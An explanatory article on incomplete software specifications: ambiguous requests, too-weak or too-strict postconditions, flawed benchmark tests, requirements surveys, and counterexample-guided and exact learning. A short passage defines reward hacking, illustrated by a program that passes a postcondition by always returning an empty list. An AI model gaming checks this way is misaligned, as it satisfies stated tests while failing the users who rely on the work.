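# Incomplete software specifications and learning requirements from counterexamples

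## What is an incomplete software specification, and what does a counterexample show?

A software specification describes what a program should do. It can be a sentence in an email, a set of tests, a formula in logic, or a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour). It usually leaves out some requirements, which are the things the user needs the software to do or avoid, whether or not anyone has stated them. A specification is incomplete if an unwanted program can satisfy it. People often notice the gap only when a program runs and does the wrong thing. Such a failure is a counterexample, which is a concrete input, run or output on which a program departs from what the user wants. Researchers in program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs from specifications or examples), formal verification and machine learning have built methods that use counterexamples to recover the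 missing requirement.

### One request, two programs

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, starts from a request that any programmer might type: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." On one reading the program keeps a single copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4]. On another it throws out every number that occurs more than once, and the same list becomes [1,3,4]. Both readings fit the English, and both take one line of Python:

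```python
def keep_one(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def drop_repeated(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

According to Lahiri, a language model typically writes the body of `keep_one` for this request. The example comes from HumanEval, a collection of Python tasks for testing code generators. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) point out that the programmer in that example wanted the behaviour of `drop_repeated` (*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*). We will assume that our user does too.

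If the user tries [1,2,3], both programs return [1,2,3] and the user learns nothing about which one they have. The list [1,2,3,2,4] is a distinguishing input, meaning an input on which two remaining candidates give different outputs. The candidate set, which much of the literature calls the "version space", contains all programs still consistent with the feedback so far. A test requiring the output [1,2,3] for [1,2,3] leaves both programs in the set, while a test requiring [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] removes `keep_one`. Real candidate sets are far larger. In *Interactive Program Synthesis*, Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) work with FlashFill, the Excel feature that infers text transformations from a few filled-in cells, and mention sets of up to 10<sup>50</sup> programs.

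*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes synthesis as an exchange between a learner and a teacher, or oracle, that supplies feedback. The teacher may be a user, a verifier, a test suite or a language model. In a membership question, the learner asks about a single case, such as whether [1,3,4] is the right output for [1,2,3,2,4]. In an equivalence question, it asks whether a program such as `drop_repeated` is right on every input, and the teacher answers yes or gives a counterexample. Jha and Seshia also define a query that takes a candidate program and the examples so far and returns a rival program that fits the same examples, together with an input on which the two programs differ. A machine can answer that query without knowing what the user wants, but the learner then needs to ask a membership question to find out which of the two outputs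 is right.

### Too weak, too strict, or both

A postcondition is a condition that must hold when a program finishes, usually one relating its output to its input. Lahiri separates the two readings with a postcondition equivalent to this one:

```python
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert {n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1}.issubset(result)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result. `keep_one` fails the first line on any list with a repeat.

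Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 write postconditions from the ambiguous description, and they show two of its attempts. One compares the number of distinct values before and after, `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))`. The other is the once-only condition, the same as the first of the two lines above. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the three postconditions give these verdicts:

| Output | Wanted? | Distinct-count condition | Once-only condition | Two-line postcondition |
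|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [1,2,3,4] | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [7,8,9,10] | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [1,1,3,4] | no | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [4,3,1] | if order is irrelevant | rejects | accepts | accepts |

A specification is too weak if it accepts unwanted behaviour and too strict if it rejects wanted behaviour. The distinct-count condition is both, because it rejects the right answer and accepts four numbers that were never in the list. Endres and colleagues describe the once-only condition as matching the programmer's intent. It does distinguish the two readings, but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The two-line postcondition rejects that program but still accepts [1,1,3,4], even though the function is supposed to remove duplicates. It also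 accepts [4,3,1], which is wrong only if order matters to the user, and in that case order is a requirement they have not stated.

Language models make similar errors on harder tasks. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a model that was asked to specify pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. The model required only that the two numbers not both be even, so its specification accepts (3, 6), although 3 divides both. On another problem, a model wrote a condition so elaborate that it rejects correct solutions. *SpecRL* (2026) discusses a specification for a method that finds the largest element of an array. Its postcondition accepts any sufficiently large number, and its precondition, a condition on the inputs, excludes empty arrays even though the method handles them. Unlike a stricter postcondition, a stricter precondition weakens the whole specification, because the program may do anything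 on the inputs it excludes.

Much of the literature uses the words "sound" and "complete" inconsistently, so "too weak" and "too strict" are clearer. For Lahiri, a sound specification does not reject valid implementations, and a complete one rejects incorrect ones. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses these meanings, so that a sound specification admits only intended behaviour and a complete one admits all of it. *VerusEval* (2026) follows Dai's usage. *SpecRL* follows Lahiri's, but compares the specification with the existing program instead of the user's intent.

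### Two things called a counterexample

When `keep_one` runs on [1,2,3,2,4], its result makes the first line of the two-line postcondition false. This is a counterexample to the program because it shows that the program violates the written specification. A machine can establish this without human input.

A counterexample shows that a program and its specification disagree, but the fault may lie in the specification. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source Python projects and hidden tests judge the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. Many valid solutions fail on the import alone. Reviewers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve. In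 35.5% of them, the tests enforced unstated details like this name, and in a further 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description did not mention.

A counterexample to the specification, by contrast, is a case where the program meets every written requirement but does something the user does not want. Suppose the only test is that [1,2,3] comes back unchanged. `keep_one` passes, but when the user later runs it on [1,2,3,2,4], the output contains an unwanted 2 even though no check has failed. The same thing can happen to software with a mathematical proof. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. IronFleet's code executed each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Other researchers disabled the part that filters out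 repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

The search for such gaps can be partly automated. Silva and colleagues' tool looks for a second program that verifies against the same specification, and for an input on which the two programs return different outputs. In one example, a method computes how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step exceeds a given distance, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462. A replacement that always returns 0 also passes verification. In the VeriEquivBench benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in single-method files allowed more than one output for some input. A language model wrote those specifications, so the figure can't be generalized to careful industrial work, but it does show that a "strong"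 label is unreliable without a check.

Still, the tool finds only that a specification leaves a choice open. We know from the task description that 0 rungs is a wrong answer. Sometimes the freedom is harmless, as with the order of the list when nobody cares about order. A specification can also leave no freedom and still be wrong, such as one that requires the output of `keep_one` on every input, which this user does not want. Dai and colleagues write that the intended behaviour is "known only to the user", so no program can check that a formula matches it.

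A program has to rely on evidence of intent, such as a reference implementation, an older test suite or another tool. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write formal descriptions of network packet formats from the published standards, and relies on the packet analyser Wireshark to decide whether each test packet is valid. In 11 cases the system found constraints in the standards that Wireshark does not enforce. In two others the generated description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a constraint it should have had. A stand-in for the user, such as Wireshark, has gaps of its own, and such gaps are also a problem for automatic measures of specification quality.

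### From single tests to complete languages

Specifications differ in how much of a program's behavior they define. Lahiri orders the checkable ones from tests, through runtime assertions and logical contracts, to domain-specific languages.

A test fixes the output for one input and leaves every other input open. A program that recognises [1,2,3,2,4], returns [1,3,4] for it and leaves every other list unchanged passes the test we wrote above. Large test suites have gaps too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that require unstated details, and some have tests that check too little to reject an incomplete fix. The engineers who reviewed the tasks often gave a task more than one label.

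There are also requirements that no test of outputs can check. In *Programming by Predicates*, Peleg, Itzhaky and colleagues prove that examples cannot distinguish two programs that return the same output on every input, even if the user has good reason to prefer one. For example, `drop_repeated` counts through the whole list once for every element, so its running time grows with the square of the list's length. A faster version would give identical outputs.

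Runtime assertions, or code contracts, are conditions that the program checks as it runs, even on inputs that nobody thought to test. But they catch a violation only when some execution triggers it, possibly after release, and checking them slows the program. They also accept any result that satisfies the condition, which for the once-only condition includes the empty list.

With a logical contract, in a language such as Dafny or Verus, a verifier proves the condition for all permitted inputs before the program runs, but the formula may still omit a requirement. Lahiri gives the example of a contract for finding the elements that two arrays share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element in the result to occur in both arrays and no element to appear twice. An empty list satisfies both conditions even when the arrays share elements. Replacing "implies" with "if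 and only if" fixed the contract, a one-symbol change that the reviewers had missed.

A domain-specific language is a small notation for one kind of task, and a description in it can be complete enough for a compiler to generate the program. The packet descriptions in *3DGen* are this complete, and the C code generated from them provably parses exactly the format described. The author may still have described the wrong format. Network protocols usually put the most significant byte of a number first, and an author who writes `UINT16` where the notation needs `UINT16BE` gets a provably correct parser for the wrong byte order. Fakhoury and colleagues compared their output with handwritten descriptions of seven formats and found three cases of mistakes by the human authors.

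A reward function grades behaviour, while these other forms accept or reject it, but it can be incomplete in the same way. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward or checks without doing what was wanted. One of the simplest examples is the program that passes the once-only condition by always returning an empty list.

### Propose, find a failure, revise

Most methods for learning from counterexamples use the same loop. The learner proposes a program that satisfies its current constraints, the teacher looks for a failure, and the learner adds any failure found to its constraints and proposes again.

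When the teacher is a verifier, the procedure has the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Take the two-line postcondition as the specification. The learner proposes `keep_one`, and the verifier returns the list [2,2], on which `keep_one` gives [2]. The learner moves to `drop_repeated`, the verifier finds nothing wrong, and the loop ends. All the counterexamples in this exchange are counterexamples to the program. If the postcondition itself is too weak, CEGIS will not reveal it. (How many rounds the loop needs depends on the candidate set and on which counterexamples the teacher picks.)

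When the teacher is the user, the loop can also bring out requirements that nobody has written down, but the user has to find the failures. Peleg and colleagues follow a programmer who wants the most frequent pair of adjacent characters in a string. The programmer starts with one long example whose answer is "bd". The synthesizer proposes taking the last two characters, which is correct for that string. The programmer replies that "cababc" should give "ab". The next proposal takes the second and third characters, which fits both examples. The programmer adds that "bcaaab" should give "aa". The synthesizer then proposes a program that lists the adjacent pairs, leaves out the first, and returns the one that comes earliest in the alphabet. This program fits all three examples but has nothing to do with frequency. To refute it, the programmer has to read the code, notice that it picks the alphabetically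 earliest pair, and think of a string whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy", which should give "zz".

That fourth example is enough to reach the right program. A user who could not read the code might well have stopped at three, because the loop ends when the teacher stops finding failures, even if some remain. Le and colleagues raise the same worry about spreadsheet users, who check a few rows and assume that the rest are fine. To address this, they have the synthesizer look for the remaining ambiguities and ask the user about them.

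## Why do people leave requirements out until they see a failure?

Suppose the user who wanted `drop_repeated` runs a prize draw, and the integers are ticket numbers. If a number appears twice, somebody has copied a ticket, so the organisers void every entry with that number. The user mentioned none of this when asking to "remove duplicates". People leave requirements out for different reasons, and what they get from seeing a failure depends on the reason.

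The voiding rule may have seemed too obvious to state. Everyone who works on the draw knows it and takes "remove duplicates" to include it. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge. *ReqBrain* (2025), which presents a language model trained to draft requirements, defines it as information that a stakeholder holds but does not explicitly share, and treats it as a source of incomplete requirements. When the user sees a copied ticket still in the list, they remember a rule they already knew and would have stated earlier if asked.

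Other cases never occurred to the user. Suppose the ticket scanner writes 0 whenever it cannot read a number. If two tickets are unreadable, `drop_repeated` removes both zeros and nobody notices, but if only one is unreadable, the 0 stays in the list and can win the prize. The user could not have mentioned this case because they did not know what the scanner does. They learn this from the failure, and the missing requirement follows from that fact and what they already wanted.

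Sometimes the user has not decided. An entrant clicks the button twice, so the same ticket arrives twice from the same person, and nobody has copied anything. Should the organisers void the entry or keep one copy? The user may have no view on this until it happens. The failure forces a decision, and the decision might depend on who complains first. (A program that sees only ticket numbers could not even tell a double click from a copied ticket.)

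Finally, writing a requirement down can take more effort than it seems worth. The user knows that the file might contain a stray letter or a blank row and could write a rule for each, but with 200 tickets once a year, looking over the result is quicker. This user learns little from a failure, though it may make the problem seem more likely to recur, and pointing at a bad row takes less effort than writing a rule. If the damage is easy to repair by hand, the user may still sensibly leave the requirement out.

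These cases look alike from the outside because in both, the user objects to something the program did. But the objection reveals less when the user has only just decided on a rule, since that decision may be less stable than a rule the user already had and remembered.

### What practitioners report

Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering, or NaPiRE, is a series of industry surveys that began in 2012. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, analyse the round of 2014/15, in which 228 organisations in ten countries completed the questionnaire. The researchers invited one respondent per company, or one per business unit in some large firms. Each respondent saw a list of 21 problems, picked the five most critical in their own experience, and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure. These five came up most often:

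| Problem | Among the respondent's five worst | Named as a major cause of project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract, open to several readings | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 |

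The 48% is a share of respondents, so it does not measure how many requirements go missing in a typical project. The top item also combines requirements that nobody had thought of with requirements that somebody knew but did not mention. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016) analyzes the Austrian and Brazilian answers from the same round, where respondents had also rated the two kinds separately, and finds almost the same ratings for both.

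The survey also asked respondents to describe causes in their own words. For incomplete or hidden requirements, the most common answers were weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people gathering the requirements, each about 9% of the stated causes, followed by time pressure at about 5%. The respondents were software practitioners, and their answers unsurprisingly explain more about why a team failed to draw a requirement out of the client than about why the client did not offer it. Across all problems, though, 42 organisations named lack of time as a cause, and 20 wrote that the customer does not know what he wants. Among large companies using agile methods, which build software in short cycles with frequent feedback, 8 of 39 wrote that the customer does not know.

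Later rounds do not establish a clear trend. The 2018 round reached 42 countries, but *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019) reports that changes to the questionnaire often rule out direct comparison. The programme of ESEIW (2024), a week of software engineering meetings, describes a relaunch with questions redesigned around human factors, especially communication. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves and colleagues, 2023) presents a separate survey of 188 people who build systems with machine learning. Almost 17% of those who answered the question said their projects do not document requirements at all, and about two thirds counted managing customer expectations among the hardest parts of the work. The researchers recruited through partner companies and social media, so these percentages may not hold for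 the whole industry.

### Grading changes the criteria

Surveys rely on memory, but in *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people work out their requirements as they went. They gave nine practitioners a language model prompt with instructions to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, not counting hashtags as entities, and describe each entity in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for the model's 100 outputs with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best agree with those marks.

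Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, adding new ones when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output and reinterpreting ones they already had. Two began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Another noticed that the model sometimes listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the hashtag rule should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this effect criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them define the criteria.

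The hashtag rule also shows that one sentence can mean different requirements to different people. One participant wanted Nike left out of the output if it came from a hashtag. Another wanted to keep Nike and drop only the hash sign. Both got the same check, which looked for the "#" character. It matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and more grading did not help because all the candidate checks were based on the same reading of the rule.

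All nine participants worked on the task the researchers supplied, although three altered the prompt. People have less reason to arrive with settled views about someone else's tweet extractor than about their own product, so some of the drift may come from getting to know an unfamiliar task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's output. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. Their argument is reasonable, but a 40-minute session is too short to test it.

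The change to the proper-noun rule also has two possible explanations that would produce the same grades. The participants may have discovered that their first rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have settled for what the model could deliver.

### Contracts have gaps too

Economists and legal scholars have long studied a similar problem, in which someone hiring another person cannot write down everything the job involves. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this research to the design of AI systems. It opens with a line from the legal scholar Ian Macneil: "a promise made and a promise heard are two different things." Similarly, someone who receives a request to remove duplicates may understand it differently from the person who made it.

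The ideal in this literature is a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every possible action in every state of the world (*Learning from Learning Machines*, 2020). *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for every input *x* and output *y*. Even for lists of ten tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs. A short rule can cover all of them, but the user has to know that it gives the right answer in cases they have never considered.

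Real contracts are incomplete, often for good reasons. Each clause takes time to draft, most of the events it might cover never happen, and the parties will know more about an event once it has happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue mainly that people manage with such contracts because culture and law supply implied terms. They propose research on AI systems that can use those outside norms to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

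Much of this also applies to software. A freelance developer who builds the website for the prize draw will not store passwords as plain text, even if the contract never mentions them. If the request to remove duplicates is unclear, the developer can use knowledge of the field or ask. Lahiri points out that a language model instead relies on statistical patterns in its training data. Those patterns reflect many customs, and `keep_one` is probably what most people who type that request want. But a default that suits most people can't supply a rule that is obvious in only one office, or settle a question that the user has not yet decided.

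A code generator may not fill in even the common expectations. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested AgileGen, which uses language models to turn a short description into structured scenarios and then into an application. AgileGen generated 22 sets of requirements from a one-sentence request for a "Time Travel Adventure" app in which children explore historical periods through interactive stories and educational games. Of these sets, 72.7% lacked edge cases, such as what happens if the child selects nothing. The scenarios omitted concrete detail in 77.2% of the sets, and in 72.8% they included goals that no test could check, such as that the child "should learn about" a subject.

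The researchers then chose one set with these faults and had AgileGen build 22 applications from it. In 81.8% of them, the button for a pyramid-building game opened a pop-up saying that the game had started, but there was no game. In 36.4%, the application stopped responding when a progress bar passed 100%. In 90.9%, children could switch freely between historical periods, which Zhang and colleagues count as a fault because they treat the periods as having a fixed order.

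Anyone who asks for educational games expects to be able to play them, so the missing game is a clear failure to fill an obvious gap. The free switching is harder to judge. The original sentence requires only that children can explore different periods, and the generated scenarios conflict on whether one must come before another. No user took part who could say which was right, and a real user might not have decided. The study also covers only one app idea and one tool, and the researchers use it to motivate their own alternative, RequireCEG, so the percentages are weak evidence about code generators in general, especially newer ones.

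Software specifications also differ from contracts in other ways. A court can fill a gap after a dispute has arisen, when it has the facts, but a program has to do something as soon as it reaches the gap, so it draws a winner from a list with a 0 in it. A contractor who ignores an implied term also risks a lawsuit or a bad reputation, while a code generator risks neither, although the company selling it might. On the other hand, the user can usually change a program after a failure without renegotiating with anyone. That makes gaps more tolerable in software than in contracts, as long as the failures can be undone. For example, a draw is easy to repeat before the winner is announced, but it is much harder to take the prize back afterward.

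### Would careful specification at the start remove the problem?

One could object that all this excuses poor preparation. Respondents to the survey by Méndez Fernández and colleagues lend this some support, since they blamed inexperienced staff, poor elicitation techniques and missing completeness checks. A good analyst would have asked what the scanner does with an unreadable ticket and learned the voiding rule from the user in the first conversation. Waiting to see a failure is a bad way to learn a requirement when that failure could injure someone or destroy data.

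In the same survey, plan-driven organisations were about as likely as agile ones to put incomplete or hidden requirements among their five worst problems. Plan-driven organisations follow processes such as the waterfall model, where requirements come before design and coding. When the groups for small, medium and large companies are combined, 23 of 45 plan-driven organisations (51%) ranked the problem this highly, as did 44 of 91 agile ones (48%). These figures give no sign that specifying early eliminates the problem, but we can't conclude that it has no effect, because companies choose their process to suit their projects and a plan-driven label doesn't guarantee a careful specification.

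Some requirements are also unavailable at the start, however skilled the analyst. The software engineer Barry Boehm used the phrase "I'll know it when I see it" (IKIWISI) for users who cannot say in advance what they want but can recognise it. If asked for a more detailed document, such a user may provide one, but its details will be guesses, and a developer who follows them exactly will build the wrong thing even though the user approved the document.

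A prototype, an early version built to get reactions, gives the user something to judge. The organiser of the draw might struggle to write a policy on double entries, but could look at a list of voided tickets and say at once that one of them should count. In Alves and colleagues' survey, about 44% of respondents said they use prototypes to elicit requirements, compared with 56% for interviews. Two of the nine participants in the EvalGen study chose to grade outputs before selecting any criteria, and both found it useful. One said grading had turned up "some rules that aren't included in the prompt." Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

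Prototypes have weaknesses too. A demonstration on 20 clean tickets will never show the user a 0, so somebody still has to think of awkward inputs. Seeing a prototype can also make people less likely to consider other designs. In the NaPiRE survey, 56 organisations (25%) reported that stakeholders have difficulty separating their requirements from solutions they already know. It makes sense to write down early what the user already knows and what would cause serious problems if wrong, and to use prototypes for questions on which the user has no opinion yet.

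### There may be no fixed target

Most of the learning methods in the next section assume that the right program is settled before the first question, and that each answer reveals a little more of it. This fits the copied tickets, where the rule existed all along, but not the double click. Suppose the user says on Monday that [2,2,5] should give [5]. On Thursday, after an honest entrant complains, the user decides to keep one copy of each repeated ticket from now on, and says that [7,7,9] should give [7,9].

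Neither answer was a mistake when the user gave it, but no program that treats all ticket numbers alike satisfies both. A learner restricted to such programs has no candidates left. A learner with more freedom may do worse and find a program that fits every answer but that nobody wanted, such as one that voids repeated numbers below 6 and keeps one copy of those above. Methods for handling mistaken answers, discussed later, do not quite fit either, because they may treat Monday's answer and Thursday's as equally likely to be wrong, when the user has replaced one with the other.

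The order in which people see failures can matter too. An organiser who sees a fraud first may adopt a strict rule and keep it after seeing an honest entrant's double click, while one who sees the double click first may start out lenient. If so, a system that chooses which cases to show has some influence over what the user ends up wanting, and there is no complete answer to what the user wanted all along.

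Shankar and colleagues suggest that tools should let users revise their criteria as they grade, and may need to ask them to grade again when the outputs change. Checking old grades for consistency is not a substitute, because users may give grades they don't believe just to be consistent. One participant did this twice, marking an output as bad to match earlier grades. A learner that assumes the user's criteria are fixed would have treated both grades as reliable.

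## How does a system learn from counterexamples, and how many does it need?

If the user's criteria keep changing, no number of failures is enough to learn them. But if the user has settled on a rule, the rule is in the candidate set, and every answer the user gives is correct, we can work out how many counterexamples a system needs. That number depends heavily on what the system proposes.

### Exact learning

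*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner that has to identify an unknown set of cases from a list of possible sets. For a program that accepts or rejects its input, the unknown set contains the inputs it should accept. Angluin's example is poker, where the set contains every pair of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership question, the learner shows a teacher two hands and asks whether the first one wins. In an equivalence question, the learner proposes a description of the whole set, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value." The teacher can refute this with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the description but loses, or with a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, which wins without fitting the description.

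Learning is exact if the learner stops and gives one final answer that is right in every case. The learner must also succeed whichever counterexamples the teacher picks, so the bounds below assume the teacher always picks the least helpful one. A real user may well pick more helpful ones.

Both kinds of question have weaknesses. If a program accepts only one secret password, a learner that asks only membership questions can't, before trying that password, distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Cases to ask about can also be hard to construct. Angluin mentions X-rays of possible tumours, which an expert can classify but a system may struggle to generate with the features it wants. Learning from equivalence questions alone can be too slow. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves this for finite automata, which a learner can identify efficiently using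 both kinds of question (a later section explains how).

### Halving the candidate set

Suppose there are *N* candidate rules, each of which accepts or rejects any given input. The learner proposes a rule that accepts an input if more than half of the candidates accept it and rejects it otherwise.

If the teacher returns a counterexample *x*, the proposal is wrong on *x*, and so is every candidate that voted the same way. These are at least half of the remaining candidates, and the learner removes them all. After *k* counterexamples, at most *N*/2<sup>*k*</sup> candidates remain. The user's rule is always one of them, so *N*/2<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 1 and *k* is at most log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

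Programs that return text or lists can give more than two different outputs for the same input. The learner can then propose the most common output for each input, and the bound still holds if the teacher supplies the correct output along with the failing input. The candidates that gave the correct output cannot outnumber those that gave the most common one, so they make up at most half of the set. The bound no longer holds if the teacher says only that the output is wrong. For example, when 16 candidates give 16 different outputs, rejecting the proposed output leaves 15 candidates, whereas supplying the correct one leaves only one.

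The bound grows with the logarithm of the set's size, so it stays small even for huge sets. For the 10<sup>50</sup> programs that FlashFill may have to consider, log<sub>2</sub> *N* is about 166. But nobody can list 10<sup>50</sup> programs and take a vote on every input, and Angluin notes that implementing this voting method directly is infeasible for most problems.

A learner can take a shortcut with some kinds of rule. Suppose an entry to the prize draw is valid only if it meets certain conditions, and the form records whether the entrant has paid, is an adult and lives locally. The learner starts by requiring every possible condition at once, including contradictory pairs such as "paid" and "not paid", so it rejects everyone. The user objects that an adult from another town who has paid should be valid. The learner deletes the three conditions this entrant fails: "not paid", "not an adult"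 and "local". When the user objects to the rejection of a local adult who has paid, the learner also deletes "not local". This leaves "paid" and "adult", which is the rule the user had in mind.

Angluin shows that this procedure gives the same verdicts as a majority vote over all the rules of this form that are still possible, without listing any of them. With *n* yes-or-no fields there are 2*n* conditions. The first counterexample removes *n* conditions and each later one removes at least one more, so the learner needs at most *n* + 1 counterexamples. All its mistakes are wrong rejections, which is convenient in a prize draw because entrants will probably complain about a wrong rejection but not about a wrong acceptance.

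### How much one failure teaches

Two examples with 16 candidates each show how much the proposal matters. In the first, the draw has a bonus prize for anyone who bought at least *t* tickets, and nobody can buy more than 16. The learner has to find *t*. The majority vote always proposes a threshold in the middle of those that remain. If *t* is 1, the exchange might go like this:

| Proposed threshold | Counterexample | Thresholds still possible |
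|---|---|---|
| 9 | someone with 8 tickets should qualify | 1 to 8 |
| 5 | someone with 4 tickets should qualify | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | someone with 2 tickets should qualify | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | someone with 1 ticket should qualify | 1 |

This takes four counterexamples, the most that the halving bound allows for 16 candidates. A learner that always proposes the lowest threshold still possible can need 15. It begins with 1, so everybody qualifies. If *t* is really 16, the user might object that someone with 1 ticket should not qualify. That rules out only the threshold 1, so the learner proposes 2. The user then objects to someone with 2 tickets, and so on up to 15. If the user had started by objecting to someone with 15 tickets, one counterexample would have been enough, but there is no guarantee that the user will choose that one.

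For the other example, suppose each ticket carries one of 16 seller codes, and exactly one code is exempt from the rule about copied tickets because that seller prints every ticket twice. A learner could guess the codes one by one. If it proposes that code 5 is exempt, the user can point to a copied ticket with code 5 that the program wrongly kept. This rules out only code 5, so the learner may need 15 failures before one code is left. It may need just as many membership questions if it asks about one code at a time, since each "no" also rules out a single code.

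If the learner proposes that no code is exempt, it needs only one counterexample. The proposal is wrong only for tickets with the exempt code, so any counterexample reveals that code. Angluin makes this point with strings of bits in place of seller codes, and observes that the proposal is again the majority vote. Each code is exempt under just one of the 16 candidates, so the majority vote exempts none of them.

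The learner could already rule out this proposal, because exactly one code is exempt, but made it to get information from the failure. That works well if the user is checking the program on old tickets. If the program is already running the draw, though, the exempt seller's customers lose their tickets so that the system can learn the rule. A system that learns from real failures therefore has to weigh how much it would learn from a proposal against the harm the proposal might do.

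### A verifier as teacher

*Synthesis with Abstract Examples* (Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav) describes counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) as exact learning with a verifier in place of the user. The verifier can answer equivalence questions automatically, but it needs a formal specification of what the user intends, which often doesn't exist.

The method splits a hard search into two easier ones. We want a program that meets the specification on every input. The learner looks only for a program that meets it on a short list of inputs, and the verifier looks for a single input on which that program fails. Both are usually general-purpose constraint solvers. In the original version of CEGIS, according to Jha and Seshia, a programmer supplies a "sketch", which is a program with gaps for the learner to fill. Here is a sketch for finding the larger of two numbers, where each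 pair of brackets offers two choices:

```
larger(x, y):
    if x [< or >] y:
        return [x or y]
    else:
        return [x or y]
```

There are eight ways to fill the gaps. The specification requires the result to be at least *x*, to be at least *y*, and to equal one of them. A run of the loop could look like this:

1. The learner has no inputs on its list yet, so it picks any filling, such as one that always returns *x*.
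2. The verifier searches for a failure and returns (0, 1), for which the program gives 0.
3. The learner adds (0, 1) to its list. Four of the eight fillings are right for this input, and it picks one that always returns *y*.
4. The verifier returns (1, 0), for which the program also gives 0.
5. Two fillings are right for both inputs. One tests whether *x* < *y* and returns *y* if so, and the other tests whether *x* > *y* and returns *x* if so. The learner proposes either of them, the verifier finds no failure, and the loop ends.

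The halving bound does not apply to this loop, because the learner picks any program that fits its list instead of taking a majority vote. Each counterexample rules out the program it refutes, but may not rule out any others. With *N* candidates, the loop could therefore need *N* − 1 counterexamples, like the learner that guessed seller codes. With infinitely many candidates, it may run forever.

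The sketch can also make a gap in the specification hard to notice. Suppose the programmer forgot to require that the result equal *x* or *y*. The loop would still find the right program, since every filling of the sketch returns one of the two numbers. But if the learner could also generate `abs(x) + abs(y)`, the verifier would accept it, because the sum is never smaller than either number. A specification that works with one synthesizer may therefore be too weak for another that can generate more programs.

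Some verifiers can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Jha and Seshia's definition of CEGIS allows for these verifiers. When such a verifier returns nothing, a failure may still exist, so the result is a weaker guarantee than the "yes" in exact learning.

### When nobody can say "right everywhere"

A user who acts as the teacher is in a similar position. Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues describe a manager who types a few messages beginning with "Hi" into a spreadsheet and lets FlashFill complete the rest. FlashFill infers a program that writes an H followed by the second letter of the person's first name, which produces "Hi" for Diane but "Ho" for Robert. The manager could easily answer a membership question about Robert, but would have to read every message, or the program itself, to answer an equivalence question. The next section covers how to choose good cases to show people.

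Angluin suggests random tests as a substitute. The learner draws cases at random, the expert classifies them, and any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is no disagreement, the learner treats the proposal as correct. It may be wrong, but we can limit the risk. Suppose we accept a program that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, and want the chance of ending up with a worse one to be at most δ. A proposal that is wrong more often than ε passes *q* independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*q*</sup>, which is no more than *e*<sup>−ε*q*</sup>. If we allow a risk of δ/2<sup>*i*</sup> for the *i*-th proposal, the risks add up to no more than δ. The number of tests for that proposal must then be at least

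*q*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2).

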